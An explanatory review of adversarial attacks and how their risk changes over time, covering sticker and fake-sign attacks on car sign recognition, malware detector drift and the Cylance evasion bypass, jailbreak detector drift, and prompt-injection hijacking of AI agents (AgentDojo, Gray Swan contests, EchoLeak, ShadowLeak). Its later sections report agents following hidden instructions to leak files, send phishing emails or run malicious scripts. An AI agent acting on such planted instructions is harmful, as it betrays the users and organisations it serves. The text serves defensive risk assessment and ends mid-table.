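Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a study presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. One car recognised stop signs, two recognised speed limits and one recognised both, which gave five functions to attack. The researchers used hiding attacks, in which stickers on a real sign keep the car from recognising it.

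Wang and colleagues chose the three published hiding attacks that had already worked on models other than the one each was designed on. An attacker who cannot see inside a car's software depends on this. They designed the stickers on two public models, which gave 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 combinations, and ran each one three times.

| Attack | Success on other models, as first reported | Combinations that worked on the cars |
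|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018), the sticker method extended to detectors | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The attacks' average success rate fell from 51.6% in the original papers to 6.67% on commercial cars. The published ranking also didn't predict which attacks would work. The attack with the highest reported rate never worked on the cars tested, although its developers had reported fooling a commercial car.

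Both successful attacks targeted the stop-sign function of the same car and worked in all three runs. The 6.67% success rate is therefore a poor estimate of the risk for anyone who drives that model. An attacker who picks the right stickers may succeed against it nearly every time, though the same stickers do nothing to the other three cars. Wang and colleagues informed all four manufacturers but didn't name the models, so owners can't tell from the study whether theirs is the vulnerable one.

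Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks because the original programs were not public, but their versions did about as well as the originals or better on the original models. They ran each combination only three times, and an attack that works half the time would fail all three in one case out of eight. Still, 84 failures in 90 runs make it very unlikely that these attacks work on most of the tested functions at anything like the published rates. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems high, because it counts all the sales of five brands, one of which they did not test, and treats one model as representative of each brand.

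### Why a remembered sign changes the success rate

Earlier studies usually measured the share of video frames in which an attack worked. Drivers care about whether the car shows the sign when it matters, and the share of frames can be a poor measure of that if the car stores signs it has already detected.

To test whether cars remember signs, Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as though the sign were there. Those three kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position, however long that took.

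Suppose an attack never works while the car is far from the sign and always works once it is close, with equal numbers of frames in each stretch. Its frame-by-frame success rate is 50%, but it fails to hide a stop sign, because the car recognises the sign from far away and remembers it. An attack with the same pattern succeeds if the aim is to make the car see a sign that isn't there, because one false recognition is enough.

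Wang and colleagues turn this into a formula. Let d be the distance over which the car can normally recognise the sign, v its speed, and t the time it needs to memorise a sign. The car then has about m = d/(v × t) chances to do so. If an attack has the same probability x of working at each chance, its success rates are

hiding a real sign: x^m

creating a fake sign: 1 − (1 − x)^m.

With x = 50% and m = 5, hiding a sign succeeds 3% of the time and showing a fake one succeeds 97% of the time. The formula for fake signs is the earlier one for repeated attempts. Hiding is harder because the car needs to detect the real sign only once. The full version lets x vary with distance.

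The formula lowers the estimated success of the published hiding attacks, even for an attacker with full knowledge of the model. RP2 hides the sign in 57% of frames but has a 6.6% chance of hiding it from the car. For FTE, the figures are 48% and 5.2%. SIB falls less, from 87% to 45%.

Memory can't be the whole explanation for the cars' resistance, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that was fooled had it. Wang and colleagues call it only "one potential major factor". The cars' recognition models may also differ too much from the public ones for the attacks to transfer.

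The formula also suggests that the test may have understated how well hiding attacks work on the road. For safety, the cars drove at 5 mph across the roof of a parking structure, which gave them far longer to recognise each sign than they would normally have. If a sign is visible from 30 metres, the memorising time is half a second, and an attack works 90% of the time at each chance, a car at 30 mph has between four and five chances to recognise the sign, and the attack hides it 62% of the time. At 5 mph the car has about 27 chances, and the attack hides the sign 6% of the time. This example probably exaggerates the effect of speed, since the formula treats the chances as independent and stickers that work at one distance often work a metre further on. Still, a hiding attack that failed at 5 mph might do better at normal speed, so the 6.67% is not a reliable upper limit.

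### Fake signs on commercial cars

Wang and colleagues calculated that fake-sign attacks should be much easier than hiding attacks, but they didn't test any on the cars. Some of the same researchers did a year later, in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They used an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or street art to people but that cars detect as traffic signs. An attacker could put one on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van, without touching a real sign. The pictures succeeded 97% of the time on cars from two leading brands, across two types of sign.

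This result is compatible with the 6.67%, which concerns a different attack, but it shows that the earlier result could not safely be summarized as "commercial cars resist sign attacks". The direction of the change fits the memory formula. It is unclear how much of the 97% is due to memory and how much to better pictures, and two cars are a small sample.

The added risk here also depends on the baseline, since a prankster could always hold up an ordinary stop sign. Ma and colleagues argue that their pictures are harder to spot and less plainly illegal than such a sign, which is an advantage for an attacker who wants to leave a picture in place for weeks.

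Most new sign attacks are still not tested on a commercial car. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) evaluates its attack on the same two collections of sign images that the sticker researchers used eight years earlier. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tests academic classifiers on photographs of altered signs printed on A4 paper. Both show that an attack is possible, but after the four-car test their success rates are weak evidence of the risk on the road.

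### The case that most organisations need not worry

In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue from cases like this one that a model is usually one part of a larger system, that other parts may stop an attack that fools the model, and that attackers tend to have easier options. Eykholt also led the 2017 sticker study. One of the paper's examples is a published attack on software that detects improper access to hospital records. Even in the attack's less demanding version, the attacker needs to know roughly 24,700 of a week's record requests, while a doctor who worked all seven days would see around 140 patients.

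Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put the argument in terms of cost. They compare a normal model with a robust one, which is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, so a company pays for protection with extra everyday mistakes. The comparison uses five quantities:

- A, the accuracy of the normal model
- z, the accuracy lost by making it robust
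- p, the share of inputs that are attacks
- cₙ, the cost of an ordinary error
- cₐ, the cost of an error caused by an attack

They assume that every attack on the normal model succeeds and that no attack on the robust model does, so the robust model gets attacked inputs wrong only as often as ordinary ones. Both assumptions favour the robust model. The expected costs per input are

normal model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

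robust model: (1 − A + z) × (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp).

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the two are equal when z = A × p. A company that has a 95% accurate model (A) and expects 1% of inputs to be attacks (p) can give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy (z), so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate.

Training costs further raise the error cost at which a robust model pays for itself. If robust training adds D per input, each error must cost at least D/(Ap − z). Suppose the robust model is 94.5% accurate and the extra training costs $90,000, spread over 10 million inputs. Then D is $0.009, Ap − z is 0.0045, and each error must cost at least $2. If the robust model's accuracy is below 94.05%, it can't pay for itself at any error cost.

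Real robust models often lose much more accuracy than this. In an experiment on small photographs, *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* reports 93.07% accuracy for a normal classifier and 82.60% for one trained to resist attacks. By the formula, more than 11% of inputs would have to be attacks to justify that loss. Under attack, the robust classifier was 52% accurate and the normal one 2%. Using those figures raises the break-even point to 17.5%, and few companies can expect that much hostile traffic.

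The result depends heavily on the two kinds of error costing the same, which Raff and colleagues say is unrealistic. Someone who receives a loan by mistake may pay it back, but a fraudster moves the money abroad. If an attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the break-even point for the same two classifiers falls from 17.5% of inputs to about 0.2%.

In 2025, Raff and colleagues published a later version at AIES, an AI ethics conference. It keeps the cost model and adds a caution that its risk categories describe an average company, not any particular one. The researchers set the values behind those categories partly by their own judgment. They rate evasion as realistic when the attacker has limited knowledge of the model, but think that the few attackers with full knowledge usually have easier ways to do damage. For example, someone who could secretly alter a medical scan could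 more easily alter the written record.

Raff and colleagues also reviewed eight documented cases and mostly found remedies outside machine learning. In one, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's face check, and took $77 million. They suggest using fingerprints or in-person registration instead. That may well be the best remedy, but the case shows that ignoring a weak model can be expensive.

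As exceptions to this advice, Raff and colleagues tell governments and their suppliers, banks, and companies whose models are built into other firms' products to take robustness seriously now. They recommend that everyone else include it in a long-term plan, because the trade-off "will change over time".

### Missing reports and changing costs

One argument for low risk is that few people have seen these attacks outside research. For network intrusion, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has ever used gradients to avoid detection. But attackers can do without gradients by making random changes and keeping whichever work best, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes.

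A lack of reports is also weak evidence that no attacks have succeeded if most successful attacks would go unnoticed. A driver whose dashboard fails to show a stop sign has no particular reason to suspect that someone put stickers on the sign. If a company notices half of all successful attacks, the chance that it misses all of ten attacks is about 0.1%. If it notices only 5%, that chance is about 60%.

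Monitoring seems to be poor. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* examined four real or simulated attacks and found that three of the targets let outsiders query the model freely, apparently with no thought of watching for suspicious use. Monitoring can work, though, because attackers tend to send many nearly identical inputs. A simple detector for this caught 93 of 100 attempts on the attack-trained classifier, and 75 when the attackers put 35 rounds of harmless queries between their real ones. With longer gaps, almost every attack succeeded but needed many more queries.

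Raff and colleagues propose getting better evidence by checking a random sample of the model's decisions by hand. If 300 checked inputs contain no attack, the company can be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 1% of the total. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checked inputs, again with no attacks. This works only if the checkers can recognise an attack, and the limit applies only to the period they sampled.

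The cost comparison can also change while the model stays the same. Cheaper attacks, including those that AI agents now help to tune, are likely to raise p, the share of inputs that are attacks. For the two photograph classifiers, if an attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, an increase from one attack per 1,000 inputs to three would make the robust model cheaper. Better ordinary security can have a similar effect because it closes easier routes. Raff and colleagues expect attacking the model to eventually become the easiest route left. The cost of an error can rise too. If a car only displays signs on its dashboard, a fake stop sign on a billboard may briefly confuse the driver. If a software update lets the car brake for stop signs by itself, the same image could cause a collision.

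## Malware and jailbreak detectors measured month by month

Malware developers release new versions all the time, so a detector's measured performance can fall within months even if nobody has studied that detector. Monthly tests show how quickly a performance figure goes out of date and how much of the lost performance retraining restores.

### Drift and evasion

Concept drift is a change over time in a model's inputs that makes what the model learned less useful. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018), a study of Android malware detectors, calls the resulting loss of performance time decay. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) defines drift more narrowly, as a change in the relation between the inputs and the correct answers. The broader definition fits malware better, because the programs in circulation change while a program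 that steals passwords remains malicious.

Ordinary drift happens for reasons unconnected with the detector, as when a new version of Android gives every app new functions, while evasion is deliberate. Field data often mixes the two, because malware developers may add features to a program and hide it better in the same update, and researchers usually can't tell why a given change was made.

Pendlebury and colleagues describe adversarial attacks as an artificial worst case of concept drift. This fairly describes the effect on the detector, but the timing differs. Ordinary drift tends to lower a detector's measured performance gradually, so a company can estimate next quarter's decline from last quarter's, whereas a new evasion method can lower it suddenly.

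### Testing in order of time

Researchers commonly tested malware detectors by pooling several years of files, splitting them at random into ten parts, and testing on each part after training on the other nine. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a random split puts some members of nearly every family in the training set, including families that first appeared in the final year. The detector therefore learns from files that would not have been available in real use.

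Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules to prevent this kind of error:

- Every training file must be older than every test file.
- Malicious and harmless files must come from the same period. Otherwise a detector can do well by recognising a file's age, for instance from a function that only newer phones offer.
- The test set must contain a realistic share of malware, which they put at about 10% for Android apps.

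The share of malware strongly affects the score. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malicious apps and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If half of all apps are malicious, 94% of its alarms are correct. If one app in ten is malicious, that falls to 64%.

The study used 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. Pendlebury and colleagues trained each detector on the apps from 2014 and tested it separately on each month of the next two years. Their main score, F1, combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malware caught, and a perfect detector scores 1. To sum up a whole period, they calculate the area under time:

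AUT = (1/(N − 1)) × the sum, for k from 1 to N − 1, of (f(k) + f(k + 1))/2,

where f(k) is the score in month k and N is the number of months. If a detector scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 in four successive months, the averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, and the AUT is their mean, 0.70. A detector that scores 0.70 every month has the same AUT. The measure is good for comparing detectors over a period, but it can hide how badly one of them is doing at the end.

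DREBIN, a well-known detector, scored 0.91 with random splits, but its AUT over two years was 0.58 in the time-ordered test. MaMaDroid, which models the order in which an app calls system functions, fell from 0.83 to 0.32. Its developers had reported scores of up to 0.99, in a test where 86% of the apps were malicious. In the time-ordered test, DREBIN caught on average 48% of the malware and MaMaDroid 20%.

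A third detector, which used deep learning, had the best AUT (0.64), although DREBIN did better for the first few months. A company that retrains every quarter might therefore prefer DREBIN, while one that rarely retrains would do better with the deep-learning detector.

These results come from Android apps that are now about ten years old, and Pendlebury and colleagues caution that other kinds of malware need their own experiments. Suitable data was scarce for a long time. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) introduced a collection of 3.2 million files. At that point, the most recent public collection of over a million files that included both malicious and harmless software was six years old.

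EMBER2024 covers 64 weeks from September 2023 to December 2024, with the same number of files from each week. The standard split uses the first 52 weeks for training and the last 12 for testing, so it follows Pendlebury's first rule, that training files must be older than test files. It probably doesn't follow the third, that the test set must contain a realistic share of malware, because half the files are malicious, which is unlikely to match the share on any particular company's computers.

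Most of the malware that reaches a detector in its first three months seems to belong to families that already existed when its training ended. In the collection, Joyce and colleagues count 75 families that appear at least ten times in the last 12 weeks and never in the first 52. These families account for 2,709 files, or about 0.9% of the malicious files in the test set. The true share of new malware is probably somewhat higher, since this count leaves out very small families and files without a family label.

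### What retraining restores

Before a company can retrain a detector, someone has to label the new files as malicious or benign. Pendlebury and colleagues compared full monthly retraining with active learning, in which people label only the files the detector is least sure about.

| Share of new apps labelled each month | Apps labelled in two years | DREBIN, AUT | MaMaDroid, AUT |
|---|---|---|---|
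| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

The first labels help most. For DREBIN, labelling 1% of the apps brings more than half the benefit of labelling them all, and labelling 10% brings about nine-tenths. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company could label 80 files a day by hand. At that rate, labelling 1% of the apps from the two-year period would take nine days, 10% would take 90, and all of them would take 900, more than the two years themselves. Even with every app labelled, neither detector regains its score from the random test.

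Retraining can also undo protection against deliberate attacks. *REPLICANT* (2026) tested drift and evasion together over three years. White-box attacks on a detector hardened by adversarial training succeeded 0.1% of the time on average over that period. Updating this detector with newly labelled ordinary files made it better at recognising new malware, but raised the attack success rate to 19.4%. Retraining it on new ordinary files and new attacked files together kept the rate to 0.6%, with an F1 score over time of 0.49, compared with 0.50 from updating with ordinary files alone.

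A company that tests only on recent malware after each update would see the improvement but miss the lost protection. The 0.6% may be too low, because *REPLICANT* used attacks learned during the original training period and did not adapt them to each updated detector.

### The Cylance bypass

Drift and evasion are easier to tell apart in the case of Cylance, a security company whose antivirus product relied mainly on machine learning. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), the company claimed that the product could detect malicious files two years before anyone wrote them and that customers did not need an update for each new piece of malware.

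For the *Predictive Malware Response Test* (2018), which Cylance sponsored, SE Labs took a model from May 2015 and blocked all updates and internet access. It then exposed the model to 45 threats that had first appeared 11 to 33 months later. The model stopped 43 of them, and the average gap was 25 months.

DREBIN lost accuracy much faster, but the tests differ too much to compare the products. SE Labs used five variants from each of nine well-publicised families, so the 45 threats were far from independent. It also did not try to alter any of the malware to get past Cylance. The test is fairly good evidence that the model could cope with ordinary drift in these families, but it provides almost no evidence about deliberate evasion.

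On 18 July 2019, two researchers from Skylight Cyber, a Sydney company, announced a way to make Cylance's antivirus product accept known malware as harmless. They had bought a copy and studied how it scored files. The model gave too much weight to features of certain trusted programs, so malicious files that imitated these features got a good score even though their harmful code had not changed. Vice reported that about 84% of the files they tested got through. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to software flaws, reports a 50% success rate in Cylance's own tests. CERT/CC considered the attack easy at either rate.

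The researchers had not warned the company. Three days after the announcement, BlackBerry (2019), which had bought Cylance earlier that year, said it had fixed the version that scores files online and would update customers' computers within days. It added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features dominated the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It also disputed that the bypass was universal, saying the method affected one component of the product and worked only in certain circumstances.

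CERT/CC expected the fix to stop the published version of the attack and make similar ones harder to find, but thought that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It advised customers to use other protection as well. Two months after the disclosure, BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reported that SE Labs had re-tested the product at the company's request, using the researchers' techniques and some others. The product blocked every altered file. This supports the claim that the fix worked, although the announcement does not give the number of files.

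Cylance's chief scientist told Vice that the company retrained its models about every six months, so on that schedule customers might have waited months for the next model. Retraining on new data might not have removed the weakness, because ordinary new malware would not have imitated the trusted programs. The company responded within days because of the disclosure.

### Jailbreaks from February to December 2023

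Jailbreak detectors have a similar problem with drift. Developers train chatbots to refuse well-known jailbreaks, and users then move on to others. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects a detector that screens prompts before they reach a chatbot. It used about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023.

The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Most of the jailbreaks were sampled to simulate what people might have sent. About 3,000 were drawn from just 76 distinct jailbreaks, found in archived copies of a website where users voted on them. For each day, Piet and colleagues picked ten at random, favouring those that had many votes or whose votes were growing fast. They found another 900 by searching through posts from online forums and prompt-sharing sites by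 hand. Where a jailbreak came without a harmful request, they added one. The data therefore tracks the changing popularity of published jailbreaks and may miss those that people kept private.

Piet and colleagues trained the detector, a small language model, on the first month of data and then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

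They then retrained the detector every week, using either labels that people gave to all the new prompts or labels from the detector's previous version. With the threshold set so that 0.1% of harmless prompts caused a false alarm, the frozen detector missed 4.2% of jailbreaks over the whole period, with a margin of error of two percentage points. Both retrained detectors missed 0.3%.

A detector can keep itself up to date without new human labels, which Piet and colleagues attribute to slow drift in the jailbreaks. Each week's jailbreaks resembled earlier ones closely enough for the current detector to label nearly all of them correctly, and the next version could learn from the small differences.

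When the detector started with only one week of human labels instead of a month, self-training made it slightly worse. It caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, compared with 98.0% for a detector left unchanged, with false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts. A detector given human labels every week caught 99.8%.

Piet and colleagues also tried to save computation by retraining on only the half of the prompts that the detector classified with the least confidence. Detection fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, again slightly below the frozen detector. In the Android study, the uncertain files were the most useful ones to add. The results probably differ because people had labelled those files, whereas a self-training detector's own labels are least reliable on the prompts it classifies with low confidence.

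Self-training also failed against attack methods unlike any in the data. Piet and colleagues created prompts with AutoDAN and with GCG, which uses gradients to search for text that weakens a model's refusals. The retrained detector caught 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that produced harmful answers and 14% of the GCG prompts that did. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers do not adapt to the detector, so their 0.3% figure applies to ordinary drift.

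### Retraining on a timetable or after an alarm

A company can retrain a detector at fixed intervals or wait for a drift alarm, which signals that the inputs or the detector's performance have changed. Retraining at fixed intervals is simple and works well while drift is slow. In the 2023 jailbreak data, a detector with a full month of human labels did as well in the final month with monthly retraining as with weekly retraining. An alarm can prevent unnecessary retraining in quiet periods, but its main benefit is an earlier response to a sudden change.

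Many alarms depend on knowing when the detector was wrong. *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (2026), a paper on keeping such signals small during an attack, describes two classic methods that track the error rate and the spacing between errors. For malware, the correct answers can take a long time to arrive. Pendlebury and colleagues cite a finding that antivirus verdicts settle only after about a year. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products had recognised at first. When the files were scanned again a month or more later, at least five unrelated products flagged each one. An alarm based on the first verdicts would have counted a detector as correct when it missed these files, and a detector trained on those verdicts would have learned to treat the files as harmless.

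Label delay also limits the benefit of retraining more often. If reliable labels take 90 days, the newest malware in the training data is 90 days old when a detector is retrained, and it keeps aging until the next retraining. Its age averages 105 days (90 + 15) with monthly retraining and 93.5 days with weekly retraining, so retraining about four times as often lowers the average by only 11%. Getting reliable labels in 30 days would lower it to 45 days with monthly retraining.

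An alarm based on the detector's confidence needs no labels. It might have worked on the 2023 jailbreaks, because the frozen detector's confidence on them gradually fell. It would probably have missed the Cylance bypass, because the model was wrong with high confidence. Cylance scores files from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (most harmless), and altering one hacking tool raised its score from −799 to 998.

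Piet and colleagues built an alarm that tests what a prompt does. When a chatbot gives a harmful answer, their system separates the suspected jailbreak from the request, combines it with ten other harmful requests, and checks whether a test model complies. It caught 51% of the AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the GCG prompts that produced harmful answers, several times as many as the retrained detector. It missed 4.1% of the successful ordinary jailbreaks from 2023 and raised false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts. Piet and colleagues therefore suggest using it to alert human analysts rather than to retrain the detector automatically.

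Retraining on either basis gives attackers a chance to poison the new data, as spammers tried to do with Gmail's filter. Self-training is especially exposed because anyone who can send prompts can contribute to the training set. A jailbreak that gets through enters that set labelled "harmless", and many copies could teach the next version to let through similar ones. Piet and colleagues found that the detector's own mistakes did not compound in this way, but they did not test deliberate poisoning. A company can reduce the danger by having people check a random sample of the new labels and by comparing each new version with the old one on a fixed set of human-labelled prompts before release. The test set needs regular additions, as any static test does.

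## Prompt injection as agents gained tools and data sources

Connecting a language model to a new data source or tool can be enough to make a company's risk estimate out of date. Security testers often use the term "agent hijacking" for prompt injection against a model that can act through tools.

### One assistant at three stages

The table follows an office assistant as the company that owns it adds features. The underlying model stays the same.

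| Stage | New entry point for an attacker | New harm possible |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Text that an employee pastes in | Bad advice, which does damage only if the employee follows it |
| Reads email and web pages | Every incoming email and every page it opens | False summaries, and leaks of private data if there is any route out |
| Sends messages and runs code | Replies to its messages, output from programs, code written by strangers | Forwarded files, fraudulent messages, malware on the employee's computer |

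Suppose the model follows 2% of the hidden instructions in its input. At the chat stage, almost no text from outsiders reaches it, so the expected loss is close to zero. Once it reads email, 500 malicious emails a year would lead to 10 hijackings. If each produces a misleading summary that costs $50 to correct, the company loses $500 a year. When the assistant can also send messages and run code, the same 10 hijackings might cost $5,000 each, or $50,000 a year. Testing only the model would not detect this increase, because the 2% rate stays the same.

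The software that connects a model to its tools is also a dependency. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* (2026) describes a malicious bug report on the code-hosting site GitHub that could hijack an agent reading it through a connector and make the agent leak data from private repositories. It also describes a fake software package that posed as an email connector and copied outgoing messages to an attacker. A test for prompt injection would have missed this attack because the package did not need to fool the model.

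### The AgentDojo hijacking tests

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published tests of how easily hidden instructions could take over an agent. The results now appear in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The testers used AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Spotlighting and similar defences later failed, to test an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

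AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack, and banking. In each scenario, an agent working on a legitimate task for its user encounters data containing an attack. The hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the best models at resisting AgentDojo's existing attacks, the strongest of which succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using a random subset of the tasks in AgentDojo's workspace environment, and tested them on the rest. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, so relying on the old attacks would have understated the rate by a factor of seven. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which suggests that an attacker may not need to know much about the system the agent works in.

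CAISI also added three kinds of harm that AgentDojo had left out: running a program from an untrusted address, stealing a user's files in bulk, and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently complied with all three. Repeating the older benchmark tests could not have revealed this.

Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average across five malicious tasks, but the rates for individual tasks differed widely. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious script worked more often than average, and it is among the most serious outcomes because it enables further attacks. A long task, in which the agent had to email out the user's five largest files, delete them and send a ransom demand, rarely worked. CAISI argues that such a task still deserves attention. An average success rate does not account for the size of the loss. A 10% chance of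 losing $100,000 is an expected loss of $10,000, compared with $90 for a 90% chance of losing $100.

When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every task had started at 57% and the attempts had been independent, the average would have risen to almost 100%, so some tasks must have stayed difficult.

### Public contests and later government tests

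In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people took part in a contest run by the security firm Gray Swan to make AI agents break their own rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated settings. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, including repeated successes against every model for every kind of behaviour tested.

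Participants could chat with the agent directly or hide instructions in data that it would read.

| What the agent did wrong | Success through chat | Success through hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Produced prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Took a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All categories | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Attempts to trigger prohibited actions succeeded almost nine times as often when the instructions were hidden in data as when they were sent in chat. An assistant that gains both a data source and a tool is exposed to such attacks, because the data can contain hidden instructions and the tool can carry out prohibited actions. Participants chose which settings to attack and how, which may explain some of the gap.

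These percentages count successes per user session. Dividing the successes by all 1.8 million attempts gives about 3.4%. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 3.2% per attempt in the next contest. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the newer contest used different models and scenarios, allowed only hidden instructions, and normally counted an attack only if the agent's final answer gave the user no sign of it.

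This second contest, also run by Gray Swan, drew 464 participants and about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

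The attack success rate also depended on what the model was operating. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 8.9% of the time when it used tools such as email and 16.2% when it controlled a computer through screenshots. The scenarios differed, but a company that adds screen control to an email agent shouldn't assume the email figure still applies.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injection, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually know less, but they may have more time or better automated tools than a contest participant, so "upper bound" seems too strong. The organisers plan to repeat the contest every quarter with new models and scenarios, arguing that fixed security benchmarks soon become obsolete.

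CAISI helped analyse this contest and has continued its own testing. For its July report on a Chinese open-weight model, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks, and none succeeded. It then ran an automated search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this search than other open-weight models but fewer than closed US models.

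Changing an agent's model can invalidate a risk estimate even when the tools and data sources stay the same. In a 2025 evaluation, NIST found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on leading US models.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other office programs. Copilot answers questions using the emails and files an employee can access, including emails from strangers. An attacker could therefore send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and leak internal data to the attacker. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

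Microsoft had installed a classifier to detect prompt injection. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that the attack email got past it because it was worded like an ordinary request to a colleague.

Aim Labs, a security research group, found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft privately. Microsoft had begun work on a fix by April and completed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The public learned of the flaw on 11 June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer using the flaw.

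Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot, but nobody is known to have exploited it, so Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling it the first known case of prompt injection being "weaponized" to steal data from a production system. Copilot had also had a similar flaw earlier. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a February 2024 attack that also came by email and gathered data from the inbox, although the victim had to click a link to send the data out. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, and six months later researchers found EchoLeak, which needed no click.

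In a comparable case the same summer, a vulnerability called ShadowLeak affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. Researchers reported it in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. The stolen data would have left from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer, so the user's employer might have found no trace of it in its own records. A company that connects an outside service to its email may therefore be less able to notice an attack, as well as giving attackers a new way in.

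### How developers repeat their tests

OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. Within days, Fortune (2025) reported that users had shared examples of successful prompt injections against it. In December, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described how the company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to find such attacks. This attacker can try an idea in a simulator, study the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the attack several times. OpenAI does not show the agent's reasoning to outsiders, so its attacker has information that real attackers lack. In one demonstration, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

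The search found a new class of attack. In response, OpenAI retrained the agent, strengthened the safeguards around it, and sent the new version to all Atlas users without waiting for a scheduled review. It published no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the update helped.

Later tests of OpenAI's models show little change between two versions. Given 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). They succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. None of these figures measures Atlas with its own safeguards.

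When Anthropic made its browser agent more widely available in November 2025, it published attack success rates for the safeguards from the agent's first release and for its new ones. Its automated attacker combined techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Opus 4.5, 7.6% of attacks succeeded with the original safeguards and 1.4% with the new ones. For three other models, the success rate fell from about 11% to about 2%.

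In 2026, Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 again with stronger attacks from professional testers. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports the results.

| Attacks used | Opus 4.5 without added safeguards | Opus 4.5 with the November 2025 safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attacker, November 2025 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
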